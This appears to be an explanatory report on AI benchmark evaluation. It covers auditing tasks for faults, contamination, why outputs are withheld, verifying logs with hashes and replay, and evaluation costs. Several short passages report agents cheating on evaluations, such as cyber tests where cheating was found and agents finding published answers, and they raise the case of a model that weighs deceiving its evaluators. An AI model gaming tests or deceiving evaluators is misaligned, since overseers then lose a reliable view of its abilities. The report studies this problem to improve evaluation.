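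On eight benchmarks, the auditing agent inspected tasks both with and without logs of earlier attempts. With the logs, the share of tasks in which it reported a major fault was 8.5 percentage points higher on average. Of all the major faults it reported with the logs, it had also reported only about 53% as major without them. The logs helped it find problems such as a test environment that had changed over time. It was better at finding others, such as tests that gave away the answer, when it inspected the tasks alone, so the two methods work best together.

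Even with the logs, the auditing agent missed some problems. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently, or 17 if partial matches count.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers can't predict every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. Specialist evaluators have this problem too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even a flawless benchmark would miss some of what matters for safety, because an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it.

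People use benchmarks to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere. An agent that passes a research test by finding the published answers has shown that it can search the web, and finding an unexpected shortcut may show real ability. But the agent will need another method when nobody has published the answer.

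## Why are stored outputs often withheld, and how can readers know they are genuine?

An evaluator who has kept every output may still refuse to publish any of it. Some of the usual reasons are good, and most can be partly addressed without releasing everything. Even if the log is published, a reader can't tell just by looking at it whether someone edited it or picked it from twenty others.

### Test answers that leak into training

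Companies train language models on text from the internet, so a model may learn the answers to any benchmark posted there, which researchers call contamination. Stored outputs can contribute to contamination even when the evaluator removes the reference answers. If ten strong models give the same answer to a question, that answer is probably right, so their outputs can serve as a rough answer key.

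An agent may also find a published log while it is taking the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns about this kind of cheating in draft guidance. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft describes whether to allow internet access during a test as a particularly consequential decision, because access can undermine the benchmark.

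*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that secrecy makes contamination harder to prevent. Developers can't filter test questions out of their training data if they don't know which questions exist, and outsiders can't check a developer's claim to have done so. As compromises, the paper also accepts keeping some items back, giving access only to verified users, and releasing everything after a fixed embargo.

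The argument about filtering holds only if developers want to filter. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), considers a harder case where a developer generates items similar to the released ones and trains on them. A filter that searches for the original wording would miss these items. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the test can substantially reduce this risk, and says that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

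The objection is much weaker for a benchmark like MMLU. Its questions and answers have been public for years, so releasing another set of outputs reveals little new information.

An evaluator can also detect contamination by withholding some items. Suppose she splits 1,000 items at random, publishes 500, and later tests a new model that scores 85% on the public half and 75% on the hidden half. The gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and 75% is the better estimate of what the model can do. But outsiders can't re-score the hidden half.

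An embargo lets outsiders check everything eventually, but perhaps only after a customer has bought the model or a regulator has accepted the score. They can check sooner if the evaluator posts the log as an encrypted file with the password beside it. This keeps the text away from programs that automatically collect training data, but anyone who wants to train on it can still open it. Some evaluators also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for in their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file.

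### Dangerous or private content

A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may need detailed questions and answers about building weapons, and a capable model's outputs could be as dangerous as the test's own answers. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they created and validated such a dataset, and to publish metadata and possibly synthetic examples instead of the data itself. Evaluators can share the originals with vetted people who have a legitimate need.

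Jailbreak tests raise a similar problem, since a full log would show readers exactly how to get around a model's safeguards. ISED suggests sending these results securely to the model's developer or to government institutes. More generally, it recommends deciding separately what to release to each of three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive material under controls, and developers get the details they need to fix their models.

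Another compromise is to publish item scores without any text. Readers can then recalculate results and run paired tests, but they can't re-score the outputs. If each item has a label, such as the name of a step in making a toxin, an attacker can use the scores to choose which model to ask about that step, so evaluators may have to withhold the labels too.

The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes sharing dangerous tests privately with other AI companies, governments and outside evaluators, and perhaps publishing a small, partly random subset with transcripts. Readers could learn a lot from a few complete transcripts about what the tasks involve and how strict the grading is. However, an evaluator who chooses the subset can leave out embarrassing cases.

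Logs can contain personal data. WildBench uses real people's conversations with chatbots, and an agent may copy names, addresses or passwords from the files and web pages it opens. Software can replace these with placeholders, but it will miss some. Redaction can also prevent re-scoring, for example when the correct answer is a person's name.

Licences are easier to deal with. An evaluator may have permission to use a set of exam questions but not to republish them. She can still release the outputs if they don't repeat the questions. If she labels each output with its question's identification number, anyone with a copy of the exam can match them.

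### Hidden reasoning and commercial secrets

Some providers hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or show customers only a summary. One motive is to stop competitors from training on the full reasoning. Outside evaluators can't store text they never received, so their logs are incomplete. They can still re-score the final answers, but they may be unable to tell whether the model identified the task as a test or reached its answer by a method that the answer doesn't describe.

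The provider could usually keep the full reasoning and let an auditor read it under a confidentiality agreement. It could also run the auditor's scanner on its own computers and give her only the counts, though she would have to trust that it ran the scanner on everything. At a minimum, the log should record that the reasoning is missing or summarised, so that nobody mistakes a summary for the original.

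Developers have other commercial reasons to withhold their logs, which may reveal an unreleased product, the design of a scaffold, or failures that competitors could publicize. Giving only auditors access protects legitimate secrets, but the public then has to rely on what the auditors report. For this reason, ISED asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer.

These reasons for secrecy don't justify leaving out basic settings, since publishing a model's temperature wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or reveal test answers. Yet evaluators rarely report it, according to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from public sources. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one field from a minimal set needed to repeat a run, which included the temperature and the token limit. For agent benchmarks,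 no record included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

Developers' records were less complete than third parties'. In 180 cases where both had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the third parties' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Some of the missing fields may be the collectors' fault, since much of the data came from Every Eval Ever.

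Most scores also have no second result to compare them with. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 showed a gap above the project's 5% threshold. The organisations may have used different settings, and the threshold doesn't account for chance, so these gaps aren't evidence of dishonesty.

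### The work of releasing a log

Preparing a log for release takes time, and evaluators get little credit for it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* concedes this, but points out that the expensive step, generating the responses, is already done. Evaluators still have to convert, check and upload the files, and a shared format and ready-made converters reduce that work. The paper distinguishes the work of a single release from that of maintaining a common archive, which needs continuing effort from many groups.

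This reply is convincing for question-and-answer benchmarks, where a converter can do most of the job, but less convincing for agents. Suppose an institute wants to publish 40,000 transcripts, and a person needs five minutes to check each one for passwords, private data and dangerous instructions. The review would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. Automated scanners could do much of it, but a single missed password might do serious damage. The institute could instead review and publish a random sample and keep the rest available to auditors.

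### What governments ask evaluators to disclose

NIST published its draft guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

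The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further than the draft, which treats transcripts mainly as an aid to reproducibility. They argued that nobody can properly evaluate an agent's safety without transcripts. In their tests of customer-service agents, the most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the accuracy scores did not reflect. They also asked NIST to recommend publishing how much each task's result varied between runs. Their evidence isn't independent of the log studies described earlier, because Kapoor and Kirgis worked on both.

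NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. In November it released a draft on a different subject, uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

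ISED's post also has no legal force. It advises evaluators to be as transparent as they safely can and to report, at minimum, the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflicts of interest. If an LLM judge did the grading, they should also report its version, its prompt, and how far people checked its grades. The minimum doesn't include publishing the outputs themselves.

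The European Union has a stronger requirement for companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code's chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models. Its Appendix 3 requires companies to show that their evaluations of these models are reproducible and have internal and external validity, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its own guidance. A company could presumably show reproducibility to a regulator or an outside evaluator in confidence, so the requirement doesn't guarantee that the public will see any logs.

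### Edited logs and better-looking runs

An evaluator who publishes everything could still have changed a few wrong answers to right ones first. A cryptographic commitment makes any edits after the commitment detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character produces a very different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code under a modern function such as SHA-256.

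When the run ends, the harness computes a hash of the log and sends it to an independent party or posts it somewhere with a reliable date. The log can stay secret, and if the evaluator releases it later, readers can recompute the hash and compare it with the earlier one. A checksum published alongside the file, as in Every Eval Ever, doesn't give the same protection against the publisher, who could edit the file and replace the checksum at the same time.

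Hashing alone does not hide a short answer. If a record contains only the letter B, an outsider can hash A, B, C and D and see which result matches the record's hash. The harness prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it reveals the record.

An evaluator can also commit to a large collection and later reveal only part of it. The harness hashes each of 40,000 transcripts, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code is left. To prove that a particular transcript was in the collection, the evaluator reveals it with 16 of the intermediate codes, about 500 bytes in total, and keeps the other transcripts secret. This method, called a hash tree, suits dangerous tests because an auditor can choose which transcripts to see after the evaluator has committed to all of them.

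A commitment shows only that the log hasn't changed since a certain date. An evaluator who invents the outputs before hashing them will still pass the check.

A published log also doesn't show how many other runs there were. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the agent's true average. Inspecting the published log can't uncover this problem, because all ten logs are genuine. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) raises the wider worry that governments may base decisions on selectively reported information.

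Medical researchers can also be tempted to report only favorable results, and many register their trials in advance. An AI evaluator could do the same by posting the model version, benchmark, settings, number of trials and grading rule before a run starts. The evaluator would then have to account for every registered run, including any that crashed. A reader who found five registrations but only one result could ask what happened to the other four runs.

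Registration doesn't stop an evaluator from running the benchmark privately first and registering only once she knows that the model will do well. With a hosted model, the provider's billing records could reveal the extra runs, but when a developer tests its own model, no one else has such records. Advance registration also seems to be rare. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to one, and it was empty for every benchmark in their collection, although their sources may not have recorded such links.

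### Having someone else run the test

Developers find it much harder to rehearse a test privately if they don't have the questions. In July 2026, NIST launched the AITE programme, which tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme is voluntary and will grow in four phases, beginning with a small number of models and tasks. NIST has cautioned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has so few tests.

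An outside evaluator can address both selective reporting and contamination, because it has less reason than the developer to make the model look good and can hold the full logs without publishing them. ISED considers impartial third parties, including the government institutes in the international network, well suited to keeping hidden test sets.

Hidden questions can still reach the developer. If the developer hosts the model on its own servers, every question passes through them during the test, and the developer could save it. The evaluator can replace the questions regularly, run the model on a machine the developer doesn't control, or ask the developer to promise not to keep the data.

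Third parties also depend on developers for access, and may get too little time or information to evaluate a model thoroughly. Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code, companies must ensure that independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim an exemption if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption matters if few organisations can do the work.

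### How many records should an auditor check?

An auditor rarely has time to verify every record, but a random sample can go a long way. If a share f of the records is false and she checks n of them at random, the chance that at least one of her checks lands on a false record is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the records are false, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding at least one. The number of checks needed is nearly the same for 10,000 records as for a million. The odds are slightly better for a small benchmark because each check removes a larger share of the remaining records.

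Falsifying 5% of the records can raise a score by 5 points. To report 69% instead of 64% on a 200-item benchmark, for example, a dishonest evaluator has to make ten wrong answers look right. All ten are then among the 138 that the log marks as right, so an auditor who samples only from those needs at most 40 checks for the same 95% chance of finding at least one. Smaller lies take more checks to find, since raising a score by 1 point requires falsifying only 1% of the records.

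These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false record she checks. If she recognises only half of them, the same 59 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of records that are false | Auditor recognises all of them | Auditor recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

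Some kinds of falsification are easy to detect. If the evaluator changed a score but not the output, re-scoring the output with a fixed rule will reveal the mismatch. If she left out inconvenient items, counting the stored items against the benchmark's list will reveal the omission. It is harder to detect an output that she invented but scored correctly.

Readers can check a stored output by sending the same prompt to the model again, but a different text or mark doesn't prove that the record is false, because genuine outputs also vary between runs.

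The auditor could instead compare averages over her sample. But with 59 items, the average from a re-run can have a standard deviation as high as 6.5 points, so she could miss a score that was falsified by 5 points.

Checking methods can also raise false alarms. If a method wrongly flags 1% of genuine records, 59 checks of an entirely genuine log will produce at least one false alarm about 45% of the time. The auditor therefore needs a method that allows for harmless differences but still detects invented text.

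### Checking that the model really wrote the text

Sampling software generates its random numbers from a seed, and anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check stored outputs. A verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compares each token in the record with the token the copy would have chosen.

Given the seed, a genuine run could usually have produced only one token at each position. Rounding can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so the verifier must allow for small differences. A token that the trusted copy ranks far below its first choice is much more suspicious. The copy predicts each token from the recorded text up to that point, so one harmless mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, as it would in an ordinary re-run.

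Checking an output also costs less than generating it, because a model has to generate tokens one at a time but can process all the tokens of an existing text together.

The verifier needs the weights, the exact prompt, the settings and the seed. The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* presents the method as a way to verify open-weight models. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights could run the check. Someone other than the evaluator should also choose the seed or fix it in advance, because otherwise she can try several seeds and keep the best output. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, four tries give her a 76% chance of a correct answer that passes the check.

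A second approach is to store extra evidence during the run. *LOGIC* (Amar Singh, 2025) describes a system that the company Inference.net designed for networks where strangers rent out their GPUs. Some might save money by running a smaller model than the customer paid for. The system records compressed log-probabilities for each token, then recomputes them at a few positions and applies a statistical test to the differences.

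The records take about 250 to 313 kilobytes per 10,000 tokens, roughly six to eight times the size of the text, and verification requires recomputing only ten tokens. Ten is plausibly enough to detect that a cheaper model wrote the whole response, because every position then carries some evidence. It is too few to detect a small edit reliably. If someone had altered 5% of the tokens, ten random checks would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

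Most customers of hosted models can't get weights or log-probabilities of this kind, but they can test whether a service behaves like the advertised model. *How to Verify an LLM API Is Real*, a company's blog post about another group's research, describes sending ordinary questions to a service and measuring how much its answers differ from a reference. A model compared with itself scores about 0.14 on this measure, the same model from two providers about 0.23, and two different models about 0.46.

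The method has an equal error rate of 10.6% with eight probes and 7.3% with forty. When the threshold is set so that both kinds of mistake are equally common, the method with forty probes wrongly flags about 7% of services that made no substitution and misses about 7% of substitutions. That is accurate enough to prompt further questions but not to prove fraud. The method also tests the service as it is today, which may not be the service that produced last year's log.

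Secure hardware lets readers verify outputs without repeating any inference. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the code and weights they loaded. If the program also signs each prompt and response, a reader can check the signatures against the manufacturer's public key while the weights stay secret. This suits closed models, but the provider has to install suitable machines and accept some loss of speed. Readers also have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before.

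Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a manufacturer. They let a provider prove mathematically that a response came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights, and the chance of a false proof passing is negligible. Cryptographers have recently extended the technique from parts of the calculation, or a single token, to whole responses. Producing a proof still takes far more computation than producing the text, so providers are unlikely to use these proofs for a benchmark run of millions of tokens.

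With agents, even a perfect check of the model's text can't show that the tool results are genuine. A forger could insert a fake tool result showing that all the tests had passed, then let the real model respond to it, so that every token from the model would be genuine. To catch this, the auditor has to rerun the recorded commands in a saved copy of the environment, or get the tool results from a system that the evaluator couldn't edit.

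## What does it cost to run a benchmark?

A short question-and-answer test may cost a couple of dollars per model, while a hard agent benchmark can cost thousands. Tokens usually account for most of the cost, so an evaluator can estimate it in advance from the number of items and the length of a typical attempt.

### The cost formula

For N items with k trials each, the cost is

N × k × (T_in × P_in + T_out × P_out) + grading + environment

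T_in and T_out are the average numbers of tokens the model reads and writes per attempt. P_in and P_out are the prices per token, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026).

Suppose an evaluator asks this model 1,000 questions once, at 100 tokens each. If it answers each in 20 tokens, it reads 100,000 tokens for $1 and writes 20,000 for another $1. If it uses 5,000 tokens per question to reason and answer, it writes 5 million tokens and the total rises from $2 to $251.

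Grading with a matching rule costs almost nothing, and even an LLM judge is usually a small part of the total cost. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, spent $4,737 on eight agents. The models that played the users and judged the results cost about $202 for nine agents.

The environment adds most to the cost of an evaluation when agents need their own GPUs. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to speed up the software that serves language models. Testing one new agent takes twelve two-hour runs and costs between about $70 and $1,650, depending mainly on the model. GPU rental makes up about $48 of that whichever model is used, which is about two-thirds of the cost of the cheapest evaluation but only 3% of the most expensive.

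The formula leaves out staff time. Kapoor and colleagues report that before they built HAL's shared software, setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week.

### Why agents are expensive

Agents are expensive because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. In an attempt with 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10.1 million tokens, although the conversation is only 200,000 tokens long. At GPT-6-Astra's price, that input costs $101. If the model writes 500 of the tokens added at each step, its output costs another $2.50, for a total of $103.50 per attempt. Running a benchmark of 100 such tasks once would cost $10,350.

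Providers offer a discount on repeated input that their servers have cached. GPT-6-Astra's provider charges $12.50 per million tokens to store new input and $1 per million to read it back. The same attempt then costs:

- 200,000 new tokens at $12.50 per million: $2.50
- 9.9 million cached tokens at $1 per million: $9.90
- 50,000 output tokens at $50 per million: $2.50

The total is $14.90, about a seventh of the original price, and two-thirds of it still pays for rereading old text. The pattern was similar in EBench, a test of robot control, where cached tokens made up 91.5% to 97.0% of GPT-6-Astra's input and 44.0% to 70.5% of its cost, depending on the set-up.

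Caching lowers the price of rereading earlier steps, but the total amount reread still grows with the square of the number of steps. An attempt with 200 steps would cost $49.80, more than three times as much as one with 100.

The next table applies the same two examples to other models. The prices for Claude Opus 4.7 come from Wang and colleagues, and those for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 from *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find the causes of events in data. All prices are per million tokens.

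| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 1,000 questions with reasoning | 100-step attempt, no caching | 100-step attempt, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $251.00 | $103.50 | $14.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $150.50 | $52.00 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $125.50 | $51.75 | $7.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $0.20 | $12 | $60.20 | $20.80 | $2.98 |
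| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 | $0.059 | $1.20 | $6.03 | $3.09 | $0.70 |

For the two Claude and GPT-6 rows, the last column includes the extra charge for storing new input. The table's costs are calculated as if every model used the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. A cheap model that takes 300 steps can cost more than a more expensive one that finishes in 50.

The examples also assume near-perfect caching. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark of long-running assistants, the share of input that came from the cache ranged from 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 92% for DeepSeek V4 Flash among the six models with measurable caching. Cached input also expires. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if an agent waits longer than that for a slow tool, the evaluator may have to pay to store its history again. For Claude Opus 4.7, storing input for an hour costs $10 per million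 tokens, compared with $6.25 for five minutes.

### Two prices for the same run

Published costs are hard to compare because researchers count them differently. *PersonaCUABench* ignores cache discounts to treat all its models alike, even though 68% of the agents' input was cached. With a 90% discount on cached input, the actual input charge would have been about 61% lower. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), also a computer-use benchmark, includes both cache discounts and caching fees. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, applies one provider's peak-hour prices to every call so the reported cost doesn't depend on the time of day.

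Prices also change after a run. In the HAL paper, a DeepSeek R1 agent cost $73.19 on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists what appears to be the same run, with the same accuracy, at $5.47. The most likely explanation is that the two figures use different token prices, since HAL's software lets users update the prices.

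Costs, like scores, can be recalculated if the evaluator saves more than a dollar total. The log needs separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens, along with the prices and the date.

### From HELM to PaperBench

In 2022, running HELM on a hosted model cost between $85 (OpenAI's code-cushman-001) and $10,926 (AI21's J1-Jumbo), according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Models that the researchers ran themselves took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours. The article puts the cost of the whole project at roughly $100,000, including $38,001 in fees for commercial models.

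HELM was expensive mainly because it was so broad. The next increase in cost came from the models. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis disclosed in 2025 that it had paid $2,767 to run seven popular benchmarks on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and $109 to run them on GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. o1 wrote eight times as many tokens (44 million against 5.5 million), but that explains only part of the 25-fold difference in cost. Most of the rest came from o1's higher price per token.

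The reasoning model o1-mini was less expensive at $141, only slightly more than GPT-4o. Still, Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, an average of about $433 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 other models, an average of at most about $30 each.

Evaluating agents raised the cost again. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on HAL's 21,730 attempts, an average of $1.84 per attempt, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. A full run of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while a full run of Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, averaged more than $450. The researchers never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

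Mistakes are expensive as well. The data leak in one of HAL's scaffolds had wasted about $1,000 by the time the researchers found it.

Hugging Face gives $2,829 as the highest cost of a single GAIA run, but the most expensive run in both the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) paper and HAL's GAIA leaderboard cost $1,686. The higher figure comes from HAL's *o3 Medium (April 2025)* page, which lists a run by HAL's general-purpose agent at $2,828.54. GAIA's public set has 165 questions, so that run cost about $17 per question. At the HAL paper's o3 price of $2 per million input tokens, $17 would buy about 8.6 million input tokens, which is plausible for an agent that may take up to 200 steps.

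PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face puts the cost at about $9,500 per agent:

| Part of the bill | Per paper | For 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tokens, using o1 | $400 | $8,000 |
| Grading, with o3-mini as the judge | $66 | $1,320 |
| GPU for 12 hours at $1.50 an hour | $18 | $360 |

These parts add up to $9,680, so the usual figure is rounded. Grading is unusually expensive here because the judge has to check 8,316 criteria. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the agent. OpenAI also made a cheaper version that looks only at the code, without running it, and costs about $4,200.

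GPUs account for more of the cost when agents have to train models. MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, has 75 data-science competitions, and each attempt can use a GPU for 24 hours. Hugging Face estimates that running o1-preview on all 75 competitions once costs about $5,500, including $2,700 for GPUs.

Evaluations from the second half of 2026 cost similar amounts, even though the models are much stronger. GPT-6-Astra cost $7.82 per episode when it controlled EBench's robot directly, or about $4,000 for all 510 episodes. The true cost is somewhat higher, because 44 episodes lack a final token count. In *PersonaCUABench*, an attempt cost between $0.26 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $3.26 with Kimi K3. The price per token explained more of this difference than the number of steps.

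### Does a more expensive run get a better score?

Often it doesn't. The HAL paper and website include these pairs:

| Benchmark | Agent | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | o3, general-purpose scaffold | $2,829 | 28.5% |
| GAIA | o3, Open Deep Research scaffold | $136 | 32.7% |
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use scaffold | $1,577 | 40.0% |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5, SeeAct scaffold | $171 | 42.3% |
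| SciCode | Claude Opus 4.1, with tools | $625 | 7.7% |
| SciCode | o4-mini, without tools | $2 | 9.2% |
| AssistantBench | Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | $780 | 13.8% |
| AssistantBench | o3 | $15 | 38.8% |

Most of these are single runs, so small gaps in accuracy mean little. SciCode has 65 main problems, so the difference between 7.7% and 9.2% is one problem. The table is good evidence that the more expensive agent was no better, but it doesn't show that the cheaper one was better. The exception is AssistantBench, where the gap is 25 points, though part of it may reflect Claude Opus 4.1's tendency not to answer when uncertain.

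The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $412 there and scored 51.1%, the best result in the paper.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, more effort brought equal or lower accuracy. This is limited evidence against using more effort, because if effort made no difference, chance alone would produce an equal or lower score at least half the time. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with a budget of millions. Across whole runs, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks.

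According to a METR note on measuring agents' capabilities, one score at a reasonable budget is enough if the agent's score levels off at a modest cost. If the score is still rising, any single figure depends on how much the evaluator spent.

### How the scaffold changes the cost

The two GAIA runs used o3 on the same questions, but one cost about 21 times as much as the other. The scaffold controls how many steps an agent takes, how much of each web page goes into the conversation, and whether the agent retries after a failure, so it can greatly change the number of tokens used.

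No scaffold is cheapest or best for every model. In HAL's web tests, Claude models were more accurate with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models were more accurate with SeeAct. General-purpose scaffolds cost less than specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually scored lower. The savings on coding tasks are probably smaller than they look, because HAL calculated costs at full price even for input that its specialised coding scaffold had cached.

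Batzner and colleagues found similar patterns in the results that Every Eval Ever has collected. On a benchmark called CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On CORE-Bench, switching from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code made two Claude models cheaper to run. The switch substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

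A better scaffold can greatly raise a model's benchmark score. Holistic Agent Leaderboard declared CORE-Bench solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with a scaffold that uses Claude Code. Correcting a few grading errors also helped. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moves GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

When both cost and accuracy change, systems can be compared by their average cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. In EBench, GPT-6-Astra cost $16.82 per success when it controlled the robot directly, and $4.99 with a harness that included π0.5, a specialised robot-control model. An attempt with the harness cost a third as much, and the figures imply that the success rate rose from about 46% to 53%. Both costs cover only GPT-6-Astra's tokens, so the $4.99 leaves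 out the cost of running π0.5.

### What eight repeats would cost

Most of HAL's $40,000 went to running each agent once. Hugging Face points out that eight runs of everything would cost about $320,000. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000 for a single agent. Because of the price, many evaluators do only one run. *OSWorld-Pro* ran each model once, following the original OSWorld benchmark, where a run can cost thousands of dollars. The paper also says that results should vary little between runs because the benchmark has more than 300 tasks.

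Cost affects even short question-and-answer tests. To save money, Epoch AI averaged four runs instead of the usual 8 to 32 when it compared hosting companies on GPQA Diamond.

The cost of repeating a run depends on the agent. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, eight runs would cost about $38 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $14,300 with Claude Opus 4.1, at HAL's prices. An evaluator with a fixed budget can therefore measure weak, cheap models precisely but may be able to afford only one run of the strongest models, which usually matter most for safety.

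### Are evaluations getting cheaper?

METR's note cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of capability quickly becomes much cheaper, while the best available performance keeps requiring more spending. Finding out which models can pass last year's test will therefore probably cost less each year, but testing each new flagship model on the hardest tasks may not get cheaper.

List prices for leading models have both fallen and risen. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, but $5 and $25 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. But its prices rose from $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 to $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, then to $10 and $50 for GPT-6-Astra.

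Longer attempts can outweigh a price cut. If all of GPT-6-Astra's prices halved and evaluators responded by doubling the attempt from 100 steps to 200, its cost would still rise from $14.90 to $24.90. Evaluators have more reason to allow longer attempts with stronger models, which can make progress on tasks that weaker ones would have abandoned.

### Who can afford to run evaluations?

In an article, Hugging Face argues that academics, government institutes and journalists trying to test the best agents now run out of money before they reach technical limits. It warns that if only leading AI companies can afford reliable results on the most expensive benchmarks, they will largely be evaluating themselves. Several of the article's writers also work on Every Eval Ever, which they recommend as a way to cut costs, but most of the article's figures come from published papers.

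Model developers can afford more evaluation than university groups can. Repeating all of HAL eight times would cost less than 1% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a leading model, but few university groups could pay for it. A developer also doesn't pay list price to run its own model.

Outsiders nevertheless run many of the best-known evaluations. A team led from Princeton University built HAL. Epoch AI, METR and Artificial Analysis test models that other organisations build, and the UK government pays for AISI's tests. Their work is evidence against the claim that only developers can afford credible evaluation. Answering a narrower question well can also be quite cheap. For example, eight runs of GPT-5 on Online Mind2Web with the SeeAct scaffold would cost about $1,370.

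Outsiders struggle to afford evaluations that are both broad and repeated. HAL ran most agents only once, and it used 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 33 of the 214 in AssistantBench. Eight repeats of PaperBench for six agents would cost about $456,000, which is beyond most groups without a large grant or government backing.

Many outsiders also depend on support from others. HAL's funders included Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI donated credits for testing its models. The routing company OpenRouter paid for Epoch AI's tests on its platform, though Epoch AI kept editorial control. A company that supplies credits can influence which models outsiders test and how often, though such support doesn't prove bias.

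Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic limited spending to $5,000 a month by default, even for customers in its highest tier, and that larger runs required special approval. Even an outsider with enough money may therefore need the developer's cooperation to finish an evaluation while the model is new.

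## How do inference budgets set the size of safety evaluations?

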